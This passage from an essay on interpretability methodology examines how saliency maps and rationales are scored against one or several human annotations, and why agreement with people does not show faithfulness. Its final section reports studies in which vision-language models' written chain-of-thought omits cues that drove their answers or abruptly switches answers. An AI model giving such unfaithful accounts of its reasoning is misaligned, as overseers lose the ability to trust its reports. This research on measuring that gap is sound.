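A score of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. Evaluators often estimate this by leaving out one annotator at a time and scoring that person's explanation against the others. The average is the *human ceiling*. In the bird example, with best match:

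- A's head has an IoU of 0 with B and 0.40 with C, so A scores 0.40.
- B's wing has an IoU of 0 with A and 0.60 with C, so B scores 0.60.
- C's combined region has an IoU of 0.40 with A and 0.60 with B, so C scores 0.60.

The human ceiling is (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.60)/3 = 0.53. Comparing this with X's score of 0.80 would be unfair, because X had three references to match and each annotator had only two. *MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about meetings, points out this mistake in the usual scoring of SQuAD, an earlier question-answering dataset.

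The remedy is to score the model against the same sets of references as the people. Lin, in *ROUGE*, a 2004 paper on a package for scoring summaries, does this with a procedure called jackknifing. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) gives an equivalent formula for a dataset with four reference answers per question. In the notation used here, the two scores are

- human ceiling = (1/n) Σⱼ max_{i≠j} s(Rⱼ, Rᵢ), and
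- model score = (1/n) Σⱼ max_{i≠j} s(S, Rᵢ).

X scores 0.80 without A, 0.48 without B and 0.80 without C. The average, 0.69, is the figure to compare with 0.53.

X still scores above the "ceiling", but this does not mean that it explains the picture better than people do. The annotators score low because they marked different parts of the bird, and X scores high because it is very close to B's annotation. An exact copy of B's annotation would score 0.87, although B scores only 0.60, because B's annotation can be among the references for the copy but is never compared with itself.

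Choshen and Abend found a similar result in grammar correction, where two existing systems scored higher than a simulated perfect system. They therefore reject an earlier proposal to divide each system's score by the human score. In the bird example, that division would put X at 130% of human performance. The "ceiling" is better understood as a measure of how closely annotators agree, and it may be low because annotators had different reasons or because they drew careless outlines.

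An average can also hide large differences between items. *QuAC* (2018), a dataset of questions asked in dialogues, reports a human F1 score of 80.8 out of 100. It also reports that a system did as well as people on 60% of questions but only 5% of complete dialogues.

### Alternatives and components

The rules so far don't specify whether several reasons in an annotation list are *alternatives* or *components* of one explanation. Suppose the list for "robin" is "orange breast, thin beak, brown back", and a model names only the orange breast. If the reasons are alternatives, any one of them is enough and the model should score 1. If they are components, a complete answer needs all three and the model should score 1/3.

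Some labels can be justified by any of several reasons, and some of those reasons have more than one part. In the earlier robin example, the classifier kept its label if the head was visible, or if the wing and tail were both visible. Evaluators can score such a case by listing the complete sets, here {head} and {wing, tail}, and checking whether the model's explanation contains at least one of them. An explanation that includes only the wing would fail. A more lenient version gives credit for the largest share of any set that the explanation covers, so the wing alone would score 1/2.

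Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, used strict scoring in a competition for programs that check claims against Wikipedia. For a claim that Wikipedia supports or refutes, a program earned credit only if it gave the right label and at least one complete set of evidence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires two sentences as evidence, one giving the location of the riots and one stating that Los Angeles County is the most populous.

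*FEVER* (2018) reports that 16.82% of claims in the dataset it introduced needed evidence combined from several sentences. Annotators considered more than one sentence appropriate evidence for 31.75% of claims, but this figure alone does not show whether those sentences were alternatives or had to be combined.

The lists were also incomplete. After the competition, volunteers checked evidence that the programs had found for 618 claims and identified 308 valid sets that the original annotators had missed, so some programs had lost credit for good evidence. The organizers gave priority to claims that many programs had got wrong under the scoring rule, so the rate of missed sets is probably lower in the whole dataset.

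However, the rule did not penalize irrelevant evidence. The second-place team had a precision of only 22%, while the fourth-place team had 92%. Under the same rule, a saliency map that covered the whole picture would get full marks because it would contain every complete set. Image evaluators would need to report precision as well or limit the size of the region.

Instructions to annotators affect which scoring rule is fair. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss texts in which a word such as "great" appears several times and the annotator highlights only one occurrence, which they consider a valid justification for the label. A method designed to find all the evidence would highlight every occurrence, as intended, and lose precision against that annotation. They therefore advise against using partial annotations to score methods that are meant to find all the evidence.

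Marks alone often don't show which of the two an annotator meant. C may have marked the head and wing because either part identifies the bird, or because the combination does. X has found a complete reason in the first case but only part of one in the second. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by asking annotators to mark each sufficient reason separately and to say which parts belong together.

### Which rule fits which question?

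In *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package*, Lin (2005) recommends best match for translations and definitions, where matching one reference is enough, but the average for summaries. He notes that a text can have several equally good summaries, which for explanations would normally be an argument for best match. The average makes more sense if a good summary should contain what many people consider important, and in his 2004 paper Lin does prefer summaries close to the consensus.

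The same distinction applies to images:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Is this an acceptable reason for the label? | best match with checked references |
| How close is it to what a typical annotator marked? | mean, or one random reference if the budget allows only one comparison |
| Does it cover everything that anyone considered relevant? | recall against the union |
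| Does it include what everyone marked? | recall against the intersection |
| Does it find the one object that all annotators tried to outline? | majority vote |
| Does it give more weight to the parts that more people marked? | weighted mask |
| Does it give a complete reason when some reasons have several parts? | at least one complete set, with a limit on size |

A benchmark can support all of these rules only if its makers publish each person's annotation separately. A merged mask of the bird's head and wing doesn't show whether three people marked both parts or whether, as here, one marked only the head and another only the wing.

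## What have benchmarks with several explanations per image found?

None of the benchmarks below compares scores for the same model explanations against one person's explanation of each image and against several people's, so they don't show how much the number of references matters. They do show how scores change with the kind of reference. The meaning of "several explanations" also varies greatly between benchmarks. It can be ten people's outlines or a list of features that a detector found in the image.

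### Ten people's outlines

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) used 1,100 photographs, 1,000 from the VOC collection and 100 from ImageNet. For each photograph, ten crowdworkers outlined the "salient area(s)" that explain the object named by the label. The study combined the ten outlines into a mask that weights each area by the share of people who marked it. If nine people marked a cat's face and two marked its tail, the face would get 0.9 and the tail 0.2, whereas a plain outline of the cat would give both a value of 1.

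Mohseni and colleagues also removed everything outside the object from the masks. Two of them traced each object exactly and used the tracing to cut away background that annotators had included by drawing imprecisely. This also removed any background that annotators had marked on purpose. Even if all ten annotators marked the rails as a reason for "train", the finished mask would leave the rails out, and a map that highlighted them would count as wrong. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure how often people treat the surroundings as a reason.

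Mohseni and colleagues tested the masks on 100 of the VOC photographs, all of cats or dogs. They produced one Grad-CAM map per photograph from a single classifier and scored it against both the weighted mask and the plain outline. The score was 1 minus the average pixel-by-pixel difference between map and mask, so they did not need a threshold. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, which means that maps that scored high against one mask usually scored high against the other.

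A statistical test confirmed that the two sets of scores differed. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the weighted masks contain additional information. The test alone is weak evidence for this, because it checks whether the two sets of scores rise at the same rate. If every map's score against the weighted mask were 0.8 times its score against the outline, the test would still find a clear difference, even though the maps would be ranked in the same order and the extra annotators would have added nothing.

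A comparison with people's opinions is more informative. Mohseni and colleagues showed the same maps to 200 participants, who rated "how good" the AI was at explaining the object on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated more strongly with the scores from the weighted masks (0.428) than with the scores from the outlines (0.268), but the weighted-mask scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in ratings (0.428²).

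The second correlation, 0.268, may be a reporting error. It is the weaker of the two but has the smaller p-value, which is impossible if both come from the same images, and 0.268 is also the intercept of the line fitted to the outline scores. The intended figure may be 0.313, the slope of that line, because the correlation equals the slope in the paper's two other comparisons. The weighted masks would still have the stronger correlation, but by a smaller margin.

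It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from having ten annotators rather than from asking what explains the label. One careful person who marked only the cat's face might have matched the ratings almost as well as ten people did. To find out, researchers would have to score the maps against one annotator, then three, then all ten, using the individual outlines and not just the combined masks.

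### What the raters overlooked

In a further study with the same images and classifier, Mohseni and colleagues also looked for biases in the ratings. Participants rated LIME's blocky maps lower than the smoother Grad-CAM maps, and the maps' scores against the masks did not explain the difference. As in the study by Zhao and colleagues, participants were also more critical of maps that missed part of the object than of maps that extended into the background.

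Third, nobody rated any map below 3, although some maps scored less than 0.3 against both the weighted mask and the outline. These maps marked only one animal in photographs of several cats or dogs. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the raters may have paid too little attention. However, one cat is enough to justify the label "cat", so the raters may have recognized a sufficient reason that counted as incomplete when compared with the masks. The study did not ask the raters for their reasons, but in these cases the score may be wrong rather than the ratings.

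### From one listed feature to three

Other benchmarks use named features instead of regions. In *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2023) introduced one in which a model must give both the right label and the right rationale. They found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often gave a wrong rationale.

*ECOR* (2024) reports that, to create the rationales, the makers asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features are useful for recognizing each category. They then searched the web for images with phrases of the form "cat which has triangular ears" and gave each image the feature from its search phrase as its only rationale. The description does not mention anyone looking at a photograph and explaining its label.

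An image found in this way may show several other features from the same list. If the phrase mentioned the cat's ears, a model that named its whiskers would be marked wrong, even if they were clearly visible. Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025) tried to correct this in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*. Each category had about seven rationales. The researchers ran a detector that can search an image for anything described in words, and kept the rationales it found with a confidence above 0.1. People supervised the process to catch mistakes and biases. The average rose from one rationale per image to about three. The paper's appendix lists six datasets, with about 314,000 images in total and averages between 2.9 and 3.5 rationales per image.

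The benchmark has four scores. Let *a* be the share of an image's listed rationales that the model names.

| | Rationales named | Rationales missed |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | RR = *a* | RW = 1 − *a* |
| Wrong category | WR = *a* | WW = 1 − *a* |

The first letter of each score refers to the category and the second to the rationales. If the model gets an image's category right, WR and WW are 0 for that image, and if it gets the category wrong, RR and RW are 0. For example, if an image of a cat has three listed rationales, and the model answers "cat" and names two of them, RR is 0.67 and RW is 0.33. Averaged over all images, the four scores add up to 100%. RR + RW is the share of images the model categorizes correctly, and RR + WR is the average share of rationales it finds.

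This rule treats the rationales as parts of one complete explanation, not as alternatives. The benchmark therefore accepts more reasons than its predecessor, but the model is also expected to find all of them.

### Reading the results

Rasekh and colleagues compared their method, CCI, with the methods from *Doubly Right* (DROR) and *ECOR*. All three use CLIP. DROR and ECOR join a category and a rationale with "because" in one sentence and check how well the sentence matches the image. CCI selects rationales one at a time and looks for the category that best fits the image and the selected rationales together. The table gives results before any training on the new benchmark, although DROR and ECOR had already been trained on the single-rationale version. Each category accuracy is the sum of the published RR and RW.

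| Dataset | RR: DROR | RR: ECOR | RR: CCI | Right category: DROR | Right category: ECOR | Right category: CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10† | 36.9% | 34.0% | 41.2% | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100† | 18.0% | 21.4% | 22.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 68.7% |
| Food-101† | 15.2% | 21.9% | 22.2% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 62.1% |
| Caltech-101† | 19.8% | 24.9% | 23.0% | 88.6% | 89.2% | 59.4% |
| SUN† | 12.0% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 45.8% |
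| ImageNet† | 2.9% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 59.9% | 56.2% | 29.2% |

The dagger marks the multi-rationale versions, which share only category names with the well-known datasets. CCI has the highest RR on five of the six, though its lead on SUN† is just 0.06 percentage points. On every dataset except CIFAR-10†, however, it gets the category right much less often than the other two methods, trailing the better one by 12 to 31 points. Rasekh and colleagues claim a new standard for both classification accuracy and rationale quality, but these figures do not support the claim about accuracy. Ranking the methods by RR instead of accuracy would usually change which one comes first.

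Training on the multi-rationale data raised CCI's RR on all six datasets, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10†, where it reached 58.9%. The RR of DROR and ECOR fell on five datasets and rose only on ImageNet†. Rasekh and colleagues attribute the drops to the way these methods treat each rationale as a separate target, which prevents them from learning several for one image. The published table has one obvious misprint, a WR of 55.04% for ECOR on CIFAR-10†, which would make the four scores add up to 154% instead of 100%.

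A chance baseline makes the RR figures easier to judge. Suppose a program recognizes an image's category and then picks rationales at random from that category's list of about seven. If the image has three listed rationales and the program picks three, it will find about 3/7 of them, or 43%. With one listed rationale and one pick, it would find 1/7, or 14%. Listing three rationales instead of one would therefore triple the score, even though the program uses no more information from the image.

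CCI clearly beats this program only on CIFAR-10†, and only after training. On images where it got the category right, CCI found between 28% and 42% of the rationales before training. After training, it found 60% on CIFAR-10† and between 30% and 41% on the other datasets. The comparison is rough, because seven is only an average and CCI had to choose from all the rationales in a dataset rather than from one category's list. It still shows that a model could get a respectable score by learning which features cats generally have, without checking which ones are visible in the picture.

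Rasekh and colleagues do not score the same outputs against both the one original rationale and the longer list, so any comparison between their results and those on the original benchmark is indirect. The scoring formula and the number of rationales a model could name changed along with the number of references.

### Are detected features human explanations?

The longer lists are an improvement when a model names a visible feature that the search phrase left out, but they are not the same as explanations from three people. GPT-3 proposed the features, and the detector tested only the presence requirement described above, that the feature is in the image. A furry body may be visible in a picture of a cat, but it doesn't distinguish the cat from a dog. Human supervision can remove features that the detector reported by mistake, but the paper doesn't say that the supervisors judged whether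 each remaining feature was a good reason for the label.

The features are not independent either, because every image of a cat draws on the same short list. The benchmark therefore cannot contain a reason specific to one photograph, such as a cat's reflection in a window. A list of three features also does not show how people differ, since one person might have named all three, or three people might all have named only the first. The benchmark is best understood as a checklist of typical features that a detector can find in the picture.

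### Averaging sentences and merging regions

TextVQA-X has separate explanations from several people. In *A First Look*, Nagaraj Rao, Zhen and colleagues (2021) built it from questions about writing in photographs, such as the name of a shop on a sign. Up to five people per question received the correct answer, wrote a sentence on why it was correct, and painted over the relevant parts of the image. The dataset has 67,055 explanations for 18,096 questions, an average of 3.7 per question.

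Nagaraj Rao and colleagues kept the sentences separate and averaged a model's scores over them, but they merged the regions into one mask by averaging them and applying a threshold of 0.5, which is close to a majority vote. If three people cited the sign as their reason for naming a shop and two cited the logo on the door, all five sentences would count as references, but the mask would keep only the sign. A model that cited the logo could get some credit for its sentence but none for its region.

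The quality checks may also have favoured explanations that resembled each other. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues noticed that most good sentences overlapped with others, and used a measure of this overlap to help identify careless workers. The method probably catches people who type nonsense, but it could also flag someone with an unusual but valid reason. They also checked by hand, which may have kept some of these explanations in the dataset.

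Nagaraj Rao and colleagues compared two ways of training their model. They trained one version with a single fixed sentence per question and another with a sentence newly drawn from the available ones in each round. The second version scored much higher on measures of similarity to human sentences. It scored 31.1 instead of 5.9 on BLEU-4, which counts shared word sequences, and 95.1 instead of 70.6 on CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words.

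The experiment shows that several references are useful in training, but it doesn't show how either version's score would have changed with fewer references in the test, because both versions were tested against the same set. The IoU of the regions rose only from 17.5% to 18.9%, which is unsurprising because both versions learned from the same merged masks.

### Several outlines of one lesion

In a comparison on chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on the test images of CheXpert, a large public collection. The researchers used these outlines as the reference for scoring both the outlines drawn by three other radiologists and the maps from seven saliency methods. Neither group had more references to match, which avoids an imbalance that can distort a human ceiling.

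All seven methods did worse overall than the three radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best. On average over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower. The gap tended to be larger for small or irregularly shaped findings, and was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists only for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, its IoU was more than twice theirs.

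The radiologists did not match the reference closely either. Their highest mean IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. But their hit rate was above 0.9 for four of the ten findings, so they nearly always agreed with the reference on where those findings were, even when they drew the edges differently. The researchers attribute some of the difference to blurred boundaries and differences in how radiologists learn to recognize a finding.

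Small differences in drawing can have a large effect on IoU when the marked region is small, even if two people mark it for the same reason. If they each draw a square 4 cells wide around the same lesion, and one square is a cell higher and a cell further to the right, the squares share 9 cells and together cover 23, for an IoU of 0.39. With squares 20 cells wide and the same shift, the IoU is 0.82.

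The radiologists knew which finding was present and were told to trace its extent, so the differences between their outlines are measurement error, not differences in reasons. Radiologists with different reasons could draw the same outline. For example, one might diagnose a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) because the normal lung texture is missing near the edge of the chest, while another relies on the visible border of the lung. The researchers note that the absence of a pattern can be evidence, but an outline of the finding doesn't show whether a radiologist used it.

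### A part scored against the whole

In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad examine a related problem, where the reference covers a whole object but the explanation marks only part of it. They ask whether saliency maps can replace hand-drawn outlines to train programs that trace objects. Maps that cover only part of an object are a poor substitute, since they should cover all of it for this purpose.

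They compared maps from nine methods with object masks on three datasets, using one ResNet-50 classifier. On VOC, mean IoU ranged from 0.40 for VarGrad and KernelSHAP to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++. They also compared the maps with masks from SAM2, a general-purpose program for tracing objects, and used two further scores. *Coverage*, or recall, is the share of the mask that the map covers, and *spill* is the share of the map that falls outside the mask. Grad-CAM maps covered only 50–60% of the object on VOC, while LIME and SHAP maps often had at least 30% of their area outside it.

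Grad-CAM's IoU of 0.70 on VOC and its coverage of at most 0.60 cannot both describe the same maps and masks. IoU can never exceed coverage, because both divide the shared area by another area, and the one used for IoU is at least as large. The IoU was measured against hand-drawn masks and the coverage against SAM2's, and the thresholds may also have differed. The choice of reference or threshold must have changed the result considerably, so readers should not combine the two figures.

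The ranking of the methods also depends on the score. On underwater photographs, KernelSHAP had the lowest IoU of the nine methods (0.29) but the second-highest localization accuracy (0.90), a measure that Somani and Prasad take from the work that introduced the pointing game. Its maps evidently reached the object without matching its shape. The images and model were the same, so its rank changed because of the formula, not because another explanation was accepted.

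In one of Somani and Prasad's examples, a map highlights only a bird's belly. They describe it as faithful to the classifier but insufficient as an outline of the bird. Even a perfect map of the belly would have a low IoU against the whole bird, so a low score does not show that the explanation is wrong. Their distinction is correct, but they do not report a test of whether this classifier relied on the belly, so it is unclear whether the map is faithful.

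### Changed scores and changed rankings

| Benchmark or study | Source of the reference | Scoring rule | One and several references on the same images and models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues | ten people's outlines, trimmed to the object | weighted mask | no; weighted masks against object outlines |
| Rasekh and colleagues | GPT-3's features, filtered by a detector under human supervision | share of listed rationales named | no; comparison with the original benchmark is indirect |
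| Nagaraj Rao and colleagues | up to five people's sentences and regions | average for sentences, one merged mask for regions | no; they varied the references in training only |
| Chest X-rays | two radiologists' outlines | IoU and hit rate | no; one reference for both people and maps |
| Somani and Prasad | object masks | IoU, coverage and spill | no; one mask at a time |

The study by Mohseni and colleagues is the best direct evidence that the choice of ground truth can change a score. The same maps got somewhat different scores when compared with ten people's marks than when compared with an outline, and the scores from the marks were closer to people's ratings. This supports asking people what explains a label instead of reusing object outlines. The study does not establish how many people to ask, and because its main comparison used only one explanation method, it cannot show whether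 methods would rank differently.

There is less evidence about rankings. Lampert and colleagues found that the order of detection programs could change with the annotator, but their annotators were all tracing the same kind of thing. None of the studies in the table ranks several explanation methods against one person's reasons and then against several people's. The arithmetic and the results from text make it reasonable to suspect that benchmarks with one annotation per image put some methods in the wrong order, but this has not been shown for image explanations.

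Some of the missing comparisons would take little work. Rasekh and colleagues could score their existing outputs against both the original rationale and the longer list, with the random program as a baseline for each. The individual regions behind TextVQA-X would allow a similar test with one to five people per question. If a method moved up the ranking, researchers would still need to know whether it had found valid alternatives or scored higher only because the target was larger. To find out, they would need written reasons for image labels, like those VariNLI-VE has for statements about photographs, and people's judgments of whether each reason is good.

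## Does agreement with people show how a model reached its answer?

Suppose researchers built the missing benchmark, with several people's written reasons for each label and judgments of whether each reason is good. It would show which explanations people accept. To conclude that an accepted explanation also describes the model correctly, an evaluator needs a further argument, which usually goes unstated:

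1. The model gave the image the right label.
2. People give certain reasons for that label.
3. A model that gives the right label uses one of the reasons people give.
4. So a correct explanation of the model's answer shows one of those reasons.

Only premise 3 fails. A classifier that uses snow to predict "arctic fox" will be right about most foxes as long as most of the photographs show snow. ResNet50 could label a picture "tennis racket" from part of the player's shorts. High test accuracy doesn't make the premise true, because test photographs from the same source as the training photographs usually contain the same shortcuts.

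Even when premise 3 is true, the conclusion is weaker than evaluators need. It justifies rejecting an explanation that shows none of the human reasons, but not accepting an explanation because it shows one of them. If people recognize the fox by its ears or by its coat, and the classifier used only the coat, a map that highlights the ears matches a human reason but is wrong about what the classifier used.

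### What the score leaves out

The following table treats the ears and coat together as the human reason.

| | Explanation shows the ears and coat | Explanation shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier used the ears and coat | agrees with people, faithful | disagrees with people, unfaithful |
| Classifier used the snow | agrees with people, unfaithful | disagrees with people, faithful if it shows the snow |

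An evaluator can use human annotations to work out which human explanation, if any, a model's explanation matches. Faithfulness also depends on how the model reached its answer, and the annotations contain no information about that.

Suppose a classifier identifies foxes by their ears and coat in 60 of 100 photographs and by the snow in the other 40. One explanation method always marks the ears and coat, as people do, so it agrees with people on all 100 photographs but is faithful to the classifier on only 60. Another method always marks what the classifier used, so it agrees with people on only 60. A developer who chose the method with higher agreement would not see that the classifier sometimes relies on snow, and might not discover the problem until it failed on a fox standing on grass.

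Extra reference annotations fix one fault in this procedure. If the only annotator marked the ears, a map that correctly shows the classifier used the coat counts as wrong, and a second annotation marking the coat corrects that. But a list of every reason people would accept could still omit the tennis player's shorts, even if the classifier used them. Adding the shorts to the list would not help, because a map of the shorts would then count as correct even when the classifier had used the racket.

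Longer lists can also allow more unfaithful explanations to pass. If the classifier used the coat but the map shows the ears, comparing the map with a single annotation of the coat would happen to reveal the error. If the list includes both features and the map is scored against its best match, the map passes.

### The case against human judges

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments of quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People want explanations because they don't understand the model. If they could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the correct answers for such a test in advance.

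One objection to human labels is that they shift the test towards what the model should have done, when an explanation method has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. For example, when VGGNet labelled a seashore "shopping cart", a person's reasons for "seashore" could not serve as the reference for judging an explanation, and few people could have given a reason for "shopping cart".

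They also reject the more practical test of whether users perform better with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

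Someone who doesn't understand a classifier can still check an explanation, for example by replacing the snow with grass and seeing whether the label changes. The evidence then comes from the classifier's response, whatever the person thinks of snow as a reason. Annotations record only what people think of such reasons, so the argument about understanding holds against them, but it is too strong if it means that people can never check an explanation.

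Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, rather than demanding perfect faithfulness, which they expect no method to achieve. A method could then be judged reliable on close-up photographs of animals but not on crowded street scenes.

### When agreement is informative

Agreement can still be useful evidence if the evaluator already knows something about the model. Let p be the share of images on which the model uses the human reason. Let q be the chance that the explanation shows this reason when the model used it, and r the chance that it shows it when the model did not. When an explanation agrees with people, the probability that the model used the human reason is

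pq / (pq + (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and r = 0.4, this gives 0.95. For a model with p = 0.3 and the same explanation method, it gives 0.46. If q and r are equal, as they are for a method that always marks the animal, the result is p, so the agreement provides no evidence about how the model reached its answer.

The evaluator therefore needs an estimate of p from another source, such as tests in which changing the background left the labels unchanged. The evaluator's conclusion would then depend mostly on those tests, and the estimate would hold only for images similar to the ones tested.

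Agreement also matters when the purpose is to help people rather than to study the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, from plausibility and faithfulness. A birdwatcher who learns that an orange breast identifies a robin can check for one in the photograph, so the explanation is useful even if the classifier relied on the garden fence.

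Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to treat a language model's reasons as arguments to assess for themselves, but they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible if the user can check the reason independently, as the birdwatcher can. Someone who relies on the explanation to decide whether to trust the classifier's next hundred labels cannot make that check.

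### Captions written into photographs

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need cases where they know what the model used. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, created such cases by writing captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could use either the object or the caption to predict the label. They trained four networks, each with a different chance, from 0% to 100%, that a random word replaced the correct caption.

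A network may not use a clue placed in the picture. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the networks on photographs without captions, expecting those that had relied on captions to do badly. All four networks had relied more on the image than on the caption for cabs, but some had relied more on the caption for cucumbers.

The researchers then asked 50 people to work out the same thing from saliency maps. They used two saliency methods and two of the networks, one trained with 0% random captions and the other with 100%. Each participant saw maps from only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the participant looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their confidence from 1 to 5.

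The maps conveyed which clue was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method conveyed the right clue, the other did not. For cabs, participants who saw maps from the network with perfect captions thought the caption mattered more, although the network had relied more on the image.

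This is direct evidence that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, but it covers only three classes, two networks and two early saliency methods. The test for the known cause is also approximate, because a network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present.

Kim and colleagues were also promoting their own alternative, TCAV. It uses example images to find a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to a concept, then reports how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. TCAV's results closely followed the approximate truth when the researchers compared the two directly. But the researchers did not ask participants to interpret those results, so the experiment does not show that people would understand TCAV better than saliency maps.

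### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, in which researchers can remove a feature without damaging the rest of the picture. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible ones. Because the images are computer-generated, researchers can leave out a bird's beak instead of covering it with a black patch. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so such pictures are not new to the network.

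One of their tests allows for several sufficient reasons. Since only 50 combinations exist as species, a few parts are often enough to identify one. If P is the set of parts that an explanation marks as important, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sufficient sets, the score for an image is

maxᵢ |P ∩ Pᵢ| / |Pᵢ|.

This is best-match scoring with partial credit. An explanation that marks all five parts always gets a full score, so the researchers also penalize explanations for marking parts that don't affect the network's output.

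Like human references, the test cannot show which sufficient set of features a network used. Suppose the beak and tail together identify a species, and so do the wings and eyes. An explanation that marks the wings and eyes scores 1 even if the network used the beak and tail, because both sets are sufficient in the data.

Other tests in the study involve the network itself. To test *correctness*, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, measure how far the network's score for the species falls, and check whether the explanation ranks the parts in the same order. They applied the full set of tests to 24 combinations of explanation method and network. Every method was weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show which mattered most. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks.

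Removing one part at a time can make redundant parts seem unimportant, as in the robin example. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true. Some of the disagreement between explanations and measured importance could therefore come from the measurement.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth. One concerns the features that determine the label in the data. The other concerns the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model learned the wrong ones. They aim for the second and define the importance of part Sⱼ as

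gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without Sⱼ),

where f is the model's output. Because g comes from the model's own responses, they can use it even when the model is often wrong.

One study extended the FunnyBirds approach to tables of numbers, time series and black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, and tested nine explanation methods. On the silhouettes, it scored how similar six methods' maps were to the measured importance, with a maximum score of 1. The best two, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, averaged 0.38, and results varied greatly between images. LIME had the lowest similarity (0.29) but the highest score (0.93) on a different measure, which tests whether a map separates important areas from unimportant ones. A random map gets 0.5 on that measure, and Integrated Gradients got only 0.51.

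The low similarity scores may exaggerate how unfaithful the maps are. The reference gives every pixel in a part the same importance, so a map that concentrates on one section of the part scores lower. Suppose only a beak of 100 pixels matters and a map puts all its weight on 40 of those pixels. With both maps scaled to add up to 1, the similarity is 0.40. The network may have used only those 40 pixels, but the reference cannot show this because the researchers remove the beak as a whole.

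The type of data also mattered. A simple gradient method had a similarity of 0.98 on the tables of numbers but 0.38 on the silhouettes. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well in another, even when both are synthetic.

### From invented birds to photographs

When researchers plant the cause of a network's answer, they can check whether an explanation identifies that cause, which they cannot do with human annotations. If they know that the network ignored the caption, a map that highlights the caption is wrong, however convincing people find it, and a map that highlights an odd feature is right if the network used that feature. Such tests can detect plausible but unfaithful explanations, which would score well in a comparison with human annotations.

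The results may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Photographs contain many overlapping clues, and some, such as a texture or the arrangement of parts, have no clear outline, so an experimenter can't cleanly delete them. To remove a real beak, someone has to paint in what would be behind it, and the painted area may itself affect the network's output. Unlike the FunnyBirds networks, networks trained on photographs have also usually not been trained on images with missing parts.

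Failures on synthetic images may not carry over to photographs either. Hesse and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and RISE did poorly on some tests because their coarse maps can't single out small bird parts. The same maps might be adequate for a car that fills half a photograph.

Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures and found that their results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. This is mildly reassuring, but the concern about real photographs is that networks don't ignore the background. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their tests alongside benchmarks with natural images, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise describe synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

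### Reasons that vision-language models write

Vision-language models can write out reasons for their answers, either afterwards or before answering, which is called *chain-of-thought* reasoning. These reasons are often convincing, but they can leave out what influenced the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied biasing cues in the text or the image. They found that models, even those specialized for reasoning, rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image, compared with explicit ones in the text. Many models also reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to a different answer. A judge who rated only the reasoning might approve of it, even though the answer did not follow from it.

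*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests the link between reasons and answers by removing one object from a photograph. The researchers created about 5,300 pairs of original and edited images and ran eight open models on them. For each pair, they measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed and whether either explanation mentioned the object. If explanations are faithful, they should mention the object more often when removing it has a large effect.

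Explanations did not reliably follow this pattern. Some omitted an object whose removal had greatly changed the probabilities, and others mentioned an object whose removal had changed them little. Reasons written after the answer followed the pattern better than reasons written before it, even though only the earlier reasons could have influenced the answer. The test checks only whether the explanation mentions the object, and a model can mention a backpack without presenting it as a reason.

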